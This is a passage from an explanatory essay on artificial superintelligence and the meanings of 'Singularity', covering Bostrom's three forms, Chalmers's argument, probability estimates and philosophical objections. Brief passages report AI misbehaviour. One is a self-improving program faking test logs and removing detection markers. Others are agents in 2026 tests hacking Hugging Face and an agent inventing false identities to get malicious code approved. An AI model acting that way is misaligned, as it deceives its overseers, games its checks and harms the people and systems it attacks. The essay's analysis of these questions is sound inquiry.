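# Artificial superintelligence and the Singularity: does more time make superintelligence likely?

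## What superintelligence and the Singularity mean

Artificial superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. The Singularity is the idea that technical progress will at some point accelerate uncontrollably, most often because machines have begun to improve themselves. Writers have linked the two since the 1960s, and newspapers now use the words almost interchangeably, but the definitions don't require them to occur together. Two centuries of incremental engineering might produce superintelligence without any such acceleration, or progress might speed up wildly for a while and stall before producing it.

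### Superintelligence and its three forms

The idea in its modern form goes back to the British statistician Irving John Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine would have to outperform every person at every intellectual activity. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

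The definition of superintelligence most people use today comes from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted social skills and wisdom among those fields as well as creativity in science. He left open what it consists of (for example, a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue) and whether it has any experiences. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it similarly, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

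In *Superintelligent*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offers a scale that makes "greatly" more precise. He grades a machine's performance in a domain from subhuman through "par-human" to weakly superhuman (better than all humans most of the time), strongly superhuman (better than all humans by a significant margin) and optimal. The last grade is needed for games like noughts and crosses, where even perfect play only draws against a competent human. He defines a superintelligence as strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain, which is stricter than Bostrom's "virtually all".

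In the 2014 book, Bostrom divides superintelligence into three forms. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human intellect can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. His example is a brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain detailed enough to think as the brain does. An emulation running at ten thousand times human speed would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

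A *collective superintelligence* is a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system across many general domains. Bostrom illustrates it with "MegaEarth", a planet with our communication technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once.

A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Nobody has met such a mind, so Bostrom compares humans with less intelligent animals instead. Chimpanzees and dolphins never acquire complex language, however intensively humans train them, and he attributes this more to the architecture of their brains than to their speed or numbers. A quality superintelligence would surpass humans in intelligence roughly as much as humans surpass these animals.

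The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had drawn part of this distinction two decades earlier. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he called a merely accelerated human mind "weak superhumanity" and doubted that it captured what mattered. He argued that a dog's mind, however much it was sped up, might think for a thousand years without producing anything a person would call an insight.

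The forms also suit different tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once do only a bit better than one. Bostrom thinks any of the three forms could eventually build the other two. If so, the differences would matter most early on, when they determine what the first such system can do right away.

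### Two hard cases

A system that beats every living mathematician but cannot run a corner shop does not meet Bostrom's definition, because mathematics is only one domain among many. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls this kind of system "savant" AI. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper that takes up her distinction, warns that excellence at one type of task does not justify assumptions about others, and that a few strange errors do not show that general intelligence is missing. Whether the system's failure at shopkeeping rules it out therefore depends on the cause. If it cannot plan a week's orders, remember what a supplier promised or tell that a customer is lying, it falls short in a great many domains. If shopkeeping were its only gap, it would still qualify, because the definition requires only "virtually all" domains. The boundary is vague because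 the definition does not specify how many gaps are too many.

A system that was superhuman at designing machines but bad at ordinary jobs, such as a cashier's, might still be enough to start the runaway progress Good described, because his argument depends only on skill at machine design.

The second case is a million copies of an average researcher. In 1998 Bostrom refused to count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and perform worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. *Are corporations superintelligent*, an essay that tests firms against the three forms, makes a similar point. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone, but no number of employees can together play great chess at one second per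 move.

Bostrom's 2014 account allows a group to count as a superintelligence, but it judges the group against organisations that exist now. He remarks that a 50 per cent rise in world population would fall far short. The world already employs millions of researchers, so another million average ones, working at the usual pace, would help science but would not amount to a superintelligence.

Unlike employees, each copy would start with its skills intact, all the copies could share a single goal, and they might pool their knowledge every hour. But they would also have the same blind spots, and they would include none of the geniuses who make MegaEarth so productive, because the copied researcher is average. If the copies ran a thousand times faster, they would meet Bostrom's definition of speed superintelligence, which is a system that can do what a human intellect can do, but much faster.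 It is less clear whether they would then outdo the best humans. A fast average mind could solve many problems by working on them for longer, but some may need an idea that an average mind never has. Vinge raised the same worry about a dog's mind run at high speed.

### Human-level AI and the self-improvement loop

*Human-level AI* is AI that matches capable humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. It is less capable than superintelligence, and most arguments about superintelligence start by assuming that someone has built human-level AI.

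*Recursive self-improvement* is the loop in which AI helps to build better AI. For example, a laboratory uses a model to write the software that trains the next model, which then writes better software for the model after it. The term doesn't imply a particular pace, and the gains might grow, stay the same or shrink with each cycle. An *intelligence explosion* is the special case in which the loop produces a rapid rise in capability. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the explosion as the process, and the Singularity as the supposed end state.

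The same paper uses a three-level scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. At the first level, a program changes its own code without necessarily getting better, as some computer viruses do. At the second, weak self-improvement, a system raises its performance inside a fixed framework, and the gains shrink over time. At the third, strong self-improvement, the system gets better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the third level.

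One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental program that rewrites its own code and keeps the versions that score well. It still depends on tests and scoring rules that come from outside. Fortune (2025) reported that when the developers tried to stop the program from faking test logs, it in some cases removed the markers they used to detect the fakes. If the score rewards the wrong thing, a program can revise itself many times without becoming more intelligent.

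### Four senses of "Singularity"

**The intelligence explosion.** Good (1962) described an intelligence explosion before his better-known 1965 paper. He suggested that people could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend more to reach that of a baby, and then that of a baby Newton. They could educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected "an explosive development in science" at that point. In 1965 he argued more briefly that designing machines is an intellectual activity and that an ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every such activity, so it would design better machines than people can, and its successors would do the same. The philosopher David Chalmers later formalized the argument.

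In Good's version, the first superintelligent machine sets off an intelligence explosion, which then produces still more capable machines. In Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), human-level AI is the trigger and leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity as a whole, so superintelligence is only a result of the explosion.

**The limit to prediction.** Vinge, who did most to popularise the word "Singularity", used it to mean "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He saw superintelligence as the cause and essence of this change, and thought that without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches. He wrote that superintelligence could come from AI, but also from computer networks that "wake up", intimate links between people and computers, or improvements to human biology. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

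Good partly anticipated this second sense when he wrote of the later machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Vinge expected the change to be fast, but the claim about prediction does not depend on speed. If people cannot foresee what a much greater intellect will do, they cannot foresee it any better when it arrives slowly. The extent of this limit is open to dispute. Some animals anticipate human behaviour well enough to live off us without understanding much of what we do, and people might likewise be able to make some simple predictions about a much greater intellect.

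**Accelerating change.** Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, extrapolates the long-run acceleration of technology. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045, and he reaffirmed both dates in 2024. He treats superintelligence mainly as a result of this acceleration, although it then helps continue it. According to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, John von Neumann had earlier spoken of technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, not the creation of superhuman minds.

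Kurzweil's sense of "Singularity" is hard to reconcile with the first two, as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2007. Kurzweil dates the event by drawing a smooth curve through it, so he is not predicting a sudden jump. He also makes forecasts beyond that date, so he does not believe that forecasting breaks down there.

**The finite-time singularity.** In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or otherwise stops making sense. Something that doubles every year grows exponentially. It will be enormous after a century, but it is still finite on any date. If instead the first doubling takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on, the intervals add up to two years, and by then the quantity has doubled infinitely many times. Some, but not all, growth equations for self-improving AI behave this way.

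This fourth sense describes a curve and would apply equally to money or bacteria, so superintelligence is neither its cause nor its result. Since no real quantity becomes infinite, the date of such a singularity is best read as the latest date by which the equation must have stopped being true. Growth in machine ability could slow well before that date, either far above human ability or far below it.

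### The claims of 2026

In the second half of 2026, AI systems write most of the code at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic puts the share at more than 80 per cent, up from low single digits before February 2025. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that Anthropic's developers still have to check that code line by line, and that humans still decide which part of it the AI should improve. The systems can also act at length without instruction, sometimes in alarming ways. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, counted about 1,200 agents in that test and found that about 700 had joined the attack. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that, in another test, an Anthropic agent invented false identities and tried to talk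 a real developer into approving malicious code. The systems still lack the ability to keep learning from their work. Bostrom compares using one to working with a brilliant, well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

Several heads of AI companies said that the Singularity had arrived or was approaching. Elon Musk said in January that it had arrived. In May, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast on 25 July, "We are now, like, in the singularity". The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) objected to Altman's remark on the grounds that AI cannot yet learn while in use or make itself smarter.

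Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took Altman to mean that the technology can now improve itself, which is Good's loop. But Altman also spoke of "one crazy exponential" with no single tipping point. That is much closer to Kurzweil's sense, and it rules out the mathematician's sense, because an exponential never reaches infinity. Hassabis's foothills also suggest a gradual climb. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained about this loose usage and observed that Altman had made much the same claim a year earlier in an essay that never defines the term.

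The replies collected in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* differ just as much in which claims they address. Marcus denied that technological growth has escaped human control, arguing that people can still "perfectly well shut this stuff off". That point bears on Good's runaway. He also pointed out that the age of abundance Musk keeps promising has not come, but none of the four senses includes that benefit. Finally, he doubted that any single moment will deserve to be called the singularity, certainly in this decade, though a denial about this decade leaves later ones open.

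Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed talk of the Singularity and of AI gaining consciousness as "made up". None of the four senses includes consciousness, and Bostrom deliberately left it out of his definition of superintelligence, so a machine could satisfy all four without being conscious.

Bostrom used Vinge's sense in his reply, comparing the Singularity to a black hole, whose edge a traveller can cross without noticing but cannot cross back. If that is right, nobody in 2026 could tell whether Altman was correct, and the claim is close to untestable. Bostrom was more definite about Good's sense, saying that AI shows the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement.

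"First stirrings" seems a fair description of the evidence, which falls well short of an explosion. AI is doing a growing share of the work of building AI, but people still choose the goals and check the output. The Hugging Face attack adds little to the case because it shows that the agents were skilled and poorly contained, not that they made themselves more capable. Investors' hopes have moved ahead of the evidence. Axios describes laboratories and investors organising around the possibility that the self-improvement loop is starting to close, including a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence that has raised hundreds of millions of dollars.

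Altman's sentence can therefore be true in Kurzweil's loose sense and false in Good's, and neither result would show that a superintelligence exists. Two questions need separate answers. Will AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks ever exist, given decades or centuries? If so, would it arrive abruptly?

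## Why more time is said to favour superintelligence

People who expect superintelligence eventually, whatever they think about the next decade, often rely on David Chalmers's formal version of Good's argument. In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers broke the argument into separate premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He meant it to support an intelligence explosion, but much of it concerns whether machines will ever pass the human level, and that part could hold even if progress stayed gradual.

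### The premises and their terms

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", which he also calls superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

1. AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
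3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

Each premise carries the proviso "absent defeaters", which means roughly that nothing stops people or machines from using the abilities they have.

The timing is deliberately loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades, so the conclusion covers the next few hundred years. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He believed the main obstacle was software, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so he gave little weight to forecasts based on computer speed.

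AI++ requires more than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. A machine that far outclassed the best scientists, writers and negotiators would meet his definition well before it was as far beyond them as they are beyond a mouse. AI+ requires slightly less than his definition, because it might beat the best human only narrowly. The argument therefore needs only its first two premises and part of the third to reach superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

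The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in New York before the paper came out, and complained that Chalmers never defined AI, AI+ or AI++. The published definitions only partly answer this complaint, because they assume a single scale on which a mouse, a person and a machine can all be placed. Chalmers concedes that someone might reject such a scale, and offers a version of the argument that uses one specific ability instead, such as programming. If people can build machines that program better than they do, and those machines can build machines that program better still, then programming ability will rise, along with any other abilities that rise with it. People can at least test programming ability, but Chalmers admits that how much else would rise with it is an open question.

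Pigliucci also accused Chalmers of extrapolating from the growth of computing power. Richard Brown, who had been at the same talk, replied in *The Singularity, Again* that the argument depends on what evolution achieved and not on any such trend, and Chalmers's paper supports Brown's reading.

### Reaching the human level

Chalmers gives two arguments that human-level AI will come. One starts from the premise that the brain is a machine, meaning that its parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. He argues that people will eventually be able to simulate this machine closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour, and that such a simulation will be AI. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone here, so the simulation would not have to be conscious.

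Some philosophers reject this argument outright because they hold that no machine could do what a brain does. Others object to the timetable. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky suggested that the brain may be too complex to emulate soon. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that scientists would probably be able to simulate individual cells and their changing connections very well by the end of this century. He allowed another century for the remaining structure inside neurons and the brain's overall architecture, and a third century for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates".

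The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that nobody could design a mind beyond the human level without completely understanding their own. Chalmers replied that engineers could copy a brain by brute force with little theory, and then learn the theory by experimenting on the copy. Some critics thought AI would lack a body or a culture, and he replied that engineers could simulate those too, with more computing power.

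More time greatly strengthens the argument from brain simulation. The human brain will not become much more complicated over the next three centuries, while the tools for scanning and simulating it can keep improving. The timeline is guesswork, but anyone who accepts that the brain is a machine has to explain why three hundred years of work on simulating it would fail.

The other argument is that natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to the history of flight, in which birds and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

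Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examined this argument in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*. Taken literally, it suggests rerunning evolution on a computer. They estimated that the world's animals, mostly insects, have about 10<sup>25</sup> neurons in total. Simulating that many neurons over a billion years of evolution, within one year, would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> arithmetic operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10<sup>16</sup>. Ordinary computers were then becoming ten times more powerful about every 6.7 years, and a century at that rate would barely reach the bottom of the range. Engineers could skip much of what happened in evolution, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10<sup>5</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup>.

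In a looser version of the argument, evolution's success is only a sign that the problem is not extremely hard. Both versions assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck. But even if intelligence arose on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> of the planets with life, every intelligent observer would still live on a planet where it had arisen. Because of this observation selection effect, our own existence may be very weak evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve.

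How much our own existence tells us about how easily intelligence evolves depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from the fact that one exists. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. One of these people knows the set-up but nothing else. According to the self-indication assumption, she should think tails a hundred times more likely, because tails creates a hundred times as many people in her position. According to the self-sampling assumption, when used alone, she should stay at even odds. The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, since more observers like us would then exist. It does so almost regardless of the biological evidence, which is a reason to be wary of it.

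Without that rule, the biological evidence matters more. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses went on to evolve memory, visual communication and tool use, and crows and elephants evolved impressive intelligence on other branches. This rules out some ways intelligence might have been hard to evolve. It does not rule out that intelligence depended on luck before the branches split, and according to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems themselves evolved only once. No other animal has reached human-level intelligence, either. Chalmers accepted that these worries had some force, and in 2012 he made the evolutionary argument secondary to the one based on brain emulation.

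### Passing the human level

To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers relies on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Almost all software is like this. If engineers reached human-level AI through machine learning, they could improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Human reproduction is not extendible, because although it creates human-level intelligence every day, nobody knows how to improve it so that every child is a genius.

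Brain emulation has the same limitation, because copying an average brain more faithfully doesn't make it more intelligent. So the method that best supports the first premise does little to support the second. Chalmers replies that emulations would help people find another method. Emulated researchers could run on faster hardware or work in large groups, and experimenters could modify them. That is plausible, but it adds a step that could take years or generations. The problem is smaller if human-level AI comes from machine learning, the method used to build the leading AI systems of 2026.

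The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that a small, finite extension is enough to pass the human level, and that more intelligent machines would then find new methods. The extension may have to be larger than he suggests, because his AI need only match an average person, while his AI+ has to surpass the most intelligent person alive. Still, human brains of much the same design already span that range, which suggests that crossing it does not take a wholly new kind of mind.

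An opponent could also claim that humans are already about as intelligent as anything can be, or that we can build minds only up to our own level. Chalmers finds both ideas possible but implausible, since it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached the upper limit. Brown reports a different worry from the philosopher Ned Block, that human intelligence might be a disparate "bag of tricks" that won't explode. If so, improving one trick might not improve the others. That would be a serious problem for a rapid explosion but a smaller one over centuries, because engineers could work on the tricks one at a time.

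The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on the proportionality thesis, which holds that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers thinks the success of his whole argument may depend largely on it. He adds that faster machines, and more of them, could account for much of the advance even if their algorithms were already close to the best possible. A being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project's scientists achieved in five years would be far beyond us, even if each of its thoughts were ordinary.

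The economist Robin Hanson found the conclusion too weak to be interesting, because human intelligence and culture are growing anyway and would eventually reach the same level. Chalmers replied that measured IQ had risen by about three points a decade. Even 300 years at that rate would add only 90 points, which might match AI+ but would fall far short of AI++.

### What could prevent it

Chalmers defines a defeater as something that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. This is narrower than Pigliucci's reading. He thought the phrase "absent defeaters" made the argument empty, since anything will happen unless something prevents it. On Chalmers's definition, if superintelligence is impossible, or if each improvement makes the next one too hard, that counts against a premise and is not a defeater. Chalmers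 admits that the distinction is blurry for limited resources, which might prevent people from using a capacity or might mean that they never had it.

He divides defeaters into situational ones, such as disasters and shortages, and motivational ones, such as a lack of interest or a ban. He considers the motivational ones more likely. Defeaters do not all change in the same way over time.

Shortages tend to ease if economies grow and computing gets cheaper, although a hard limit on energy or materials would remain. Chalmers expects foreseeable energy supplies to be enough for many generations of AI+.

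A refusal to build superintelligence would be difficult to keep up for three centuries, because every group able to build it would have to hold back in every generation. When Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might block the research, the consensus was that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to get there first. Even a worldwide ban with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century.

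The risk of disaster, by contrast, accumulates over time. Brown reports that at a seminar on the paper, the philosopher Jesse Prinz argued that human extinction was more likely than a singularity, and listed a global pandemic and a failed scientific experiment among the possible causes. Chalmers replied that Prinz might be right, but that he was content with a conclusion that holds absent defeaters. That reply protects his argument, but a forecast of whether superintelligence will arrive still has to account for disasters. Over a long enough period, permanent disasters matter most. A nuclear war that set technology back eighty years would greatly change a forecast for 2100 but only slightly change one for 2500.

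An AI+ might also decline to build a successor, either because its designers made it that way or because it judged a successor to be against its interests, and it might stop others from building one. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed making such a system, an "AI Nanny" that would prevent further AI+ until people understood the risks. Chalmers doubted that this would work, because a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary system of the same intelligence, so a rival would probably overtake it before it was ready. If a nanny did succeed, though, it might last much longer than a human ban. So although more time gives people more chances to break a ban, it also makes it more likely that someone will create one that nobody can break.

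### What a longer horizon does to a probability

These arguments don't give a probability, but an invented example can show how the probability depends on the length of time considered. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that superintelligence is impossible and that, if it is possible, each year of research has a 2 per cent chance of producing it. The chance that it arrives within *n* years is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>).

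| Years of research | Chance that it has arrived | Chance that it is impossible, if it has not arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31% | 29% |
| 50 | 51% | 41% |
| 100 | 69% | 65% |
| 200 | 79% | 93% |

Someone who accepted these figures in 2026 would think superintelligence unlikely by 2050 but likely by 2126, even without expecting research to speed up. The total never exceeds 80 per cent, because more time does not help if superintelligence is impossible. The risk of permanent disaster would lower that ceiling. With a 0.2 per cent chance of extinction each year, it would fall to about 73 per cent.

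The last column shows how failure should change the forecast. Picture 1,000 possible worlds, in 200 of which superintelligence is impossible. After a century of research, about 106 of the other 800 would still not have it. An observer who has seen a century of failure must be in one of these 306 worlds, and superintelligence is impossible in 200 of them, or 65 per cent. The chance of superintelligence in the following century would then be about 30 per cent, less than half of what it was at the start. People should therefore lower their forecasts after a long run of failures, even though a longer horizon raises the forecast they make today.

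Danaher (2012), in *The Singularity: Overview and Framework*, put the chance of AI+ at about 75 per cent, with no deadline, and doubted that it mattered whether it took a decade or a thousand years. He treated the intelligence explosion as a separate claim and did not feel able to give it a probability.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, developed the method in much more detail, though for human-level AI, not superintelligence. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and asked what that person should believe now. Each year, the person heard only how much labour and computing had gone into AI and that it had not yet succeeded.

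Davidson began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. After *N* sunrises and no failures, the rule gives a chance of (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). Applied to 64 years without human-level AI, it gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and a 20 per cent chance by 2036. But applied when the field was founded, it gives a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year and, as Epoch AI (2022) pointed out in *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a 91 per cent chance within ten years.

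Davidson therefore replaced the 50 per cent with a guess based on comparable cases, such as ambitious technologies that a scientific field had set out to build. His central figure for the first year was 1 in 300, and he favoured a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Each year without success then lowers the estimate a little, to 1/(300 + *n*) after *n* years, or 1 in 364 by 2020. This gives a 4 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2036. The chance rises to 8 per cent if one measures attempts by the growth in researchers' work instead of by calendar years, and to 15 per cent if one measures them by the growth in computing, because both were increasing quickly and so each year counted as more attempts.

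He combined these versions and set aside some initial probability that human-level AI is impossible:

| Davidson's estimate | By 2036 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 5% |
| Central | 8% | 20% |
| High | 18% | 35% |

The central estimate is far below the invented example, mostly because the yearly chance starts lower. Davidson's method also allows for the possibility that the problem is solvable but harder than people first thought, so failure raises the chance of impossibility less than it would if the yearly chance were fixed. In one test, he used the example's starting figures, a 20 per cent chance of impossibility and a first-year chance of 1 in 50. By 2020, after 64 years, the chance of impossibility had risen to 37 per cent. It would have reached 48 per cent if the yearly chance had stayed at 2 per cent.

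Davidson stressed that his inputs were highly subjective. He found that very low forecasts came mainly from a low initial guess, and that the decades of failure since 1956 did little to lower them. The method also ignores what AI systems can do, which by 2026 is a great deal. It is more useful as a starting point for someone who knows almost nothing about the technology than as a current forecast.

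Chalmers's premises make a good case that superintelligence is possible, and the arithmetic shows why the chance that it has arrived grows with the horizon. But the arithmetic depends on research continuing, since a century in which nobody worked on AI would add almost nothing to that chance. It also depends on the yearly chance not falling towards zero too quickly. In Davidson's model, it falls slowly enough that success eventually becomes almost certain, provided that human-level AI is possible. If the 2 per cent in the invented example instead shrank by a twentieth each year, because researchers solved the easy problems first, the total would never pass about 26 per cent.

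## Whether anything rules superintelligence out for good

More time makes superintelligence more likely only if no barrier to it is permanent. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of a permanent barrier should expect even a thousand years of research to fail. People have tried to justify that kind of confidence by arguing that machines cannot match people at all, that there is little room above the human level, that "far above human" is meaningless, or that no one will ever get the chance to build a superintelligent machine.

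### Gödel's theorem and human insight

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. He showed how to construct, for each such system, a statement that amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement". The system cannot prove the statement, so the statement is true. The philosopher John Lucas (in 1961) and the physicist Roger Penrose (in 1989) argued that people can see that the statement is true, although the system cannot prove it. Computer programs follow formal rules, so Lucas and Penrose concluded that no program can have all the mathematical insight that people have.

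The usual reply is that people can prove only that the system's Gödel statement is true if the system is consistent, and a program can prove that too. To conclude that the statement is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent, and nobody can be certain of that for a system complicated enough to describe their own reasoning.

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) assume the missing knowledge and prove a narrower theorem. They consider an AI system that reads a computer program and either judges whether the program will eventually stop or answers "don't know", and they show that no such system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. The system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim, and *trusted* if its users assume that it is accurate. It is *human-level* only if it can solve every problem to which a person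 has a provably correct solution.

In the simplest case, the proof uses a program that queries the AI about whether the program itself will stop. The program runs for ever if the AI answers that it will stop, and stops at once if the AI gives any other answer. An accurate AI can't answer that the program will stop, because that answer would then be false. The program therefore stops, and anyone who trusts the AI to be accurate can work this out, but the AI can't give that answer itself.

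The theorem is sound, but the weakness it exposes is small. A second AI that trusted the first could solve the problem easily. People have the same weakness. Roger Penrose, for example, cannot truthfully assert the sentence "Roger Penrose will never assert this sentence". Asserting it would make it false, but if he never does, it is true, and everyone else can say so. This limit does not make him a worse physicist, and a machine that failed only at puzzles about itself could still greatly exceed people in virtually all domains.

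Penrose's own position also leaves superintelligence possible. According to Guerzhoy's *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Penrose allows that human thought may be some kind of computation, though not one that ordinary computers can perform. If brains use some unknown physics, engineers might eventually build machines that use it too.

### Systems that nobody can model

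In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that computers could never match human intelligence, even if the mind is entirely physical. Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. Human intelligence, they say, comes from a complex system, an organism that keeps changing, exchanges energy with its surroundings and behaves differently in each new context. In their view, mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes, so no program can reproduce what they do. Faster computers would not help, because they would still be running incomplete models.

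The formal part of their case concerns *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if the average of one example over a long time is the same as the average of many examples at once. They borrow a gamble from Ole Peters to show how this can fail. Each round multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability, so the average across all players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a win and a loss turn £100 into £90, so a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round. Almost everyone ends up close to zero while the average keeps rising.

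Machine learning has difficulty with processes like this. A program learns by reducing its errors on past data, and its success on those data reliably predicts future success only if future data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith think human life constantly produces situations outside that distribution, so past success doesn't guarantee that a program will handle them.

Critics of Landgrebe and Smith point out that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function, presumably including whatever function a brain computes. Landgrebe and Smith correctly answer that the theorem behind this claim guarantees only that suitable network settings exist. Training might never find them, and the theorem covers only fixed functions over a bounded range of inputs.

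Other critics appeal to the physicist David Deutsch, who proposed that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith call this a conjecture, and add that simulating a brain would require the equations and starting state for roughly 10<sup>26</sup> particles, which nobody can measure. But a simulation would need that much detail only if it had to be exact, and Chalmers's argument from brain simulation requires only approximate patterns of behaviour.

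They also object that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one path through an unpredictable world and could not forecast that world. But a person also follows only one path, and a simulated brain that coped with life as well as the original would be human-level AI, whether or not it could forecast anything.

The brain is the largest difficulty for Landgrebe and Smith. They define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they think brains have it. Brains do this without a complete mathematical model of their surroundings, so coping with an unpredictable world can't require one. They would have to show that neurons can do something here that no computer can. It isn't enough that computers have no guarantee of responding adequately, because people have no guarantee either.

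They do predict that machines will fail on material absent from their training data. As evidence, they cite SWE-bench Pro, a programming test that includes code withheld from the public. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on it when it was released in 2025, while comparable models scored above 70 per cent on an older, public test. They concede that the new test was also harder, and that flawed tests cannot prove machine intelligence impossible.

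Later results count against the prediction. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted on the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, says AI went from adding four-digit numbers unreliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. If that solution holds up, the model can't have copied it from its training data, because nobody had solved the problem before. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly answer that mathematics has fixed rules and everyday life does not, but they would then be giving up their broader claim that machines fail whenever the material is new.

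### The attempt to prove it intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim a mathematical proof. They grant that thinking is a form of computation and that some program would behave like a human. They argue that nobody could find that program by learning from data in any realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. The engineer can collect error-free examples of situations paired with what people do in them, and can use any learning method, present or future. The target is very low. For a situation *s*, let *B<sub>s</sub>* be the set of human-like behaviours and *B* the set of all possible behaviours. The engineer needs a program *A*, below some maximum length, such that

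Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B<sub>s</sub>*] ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

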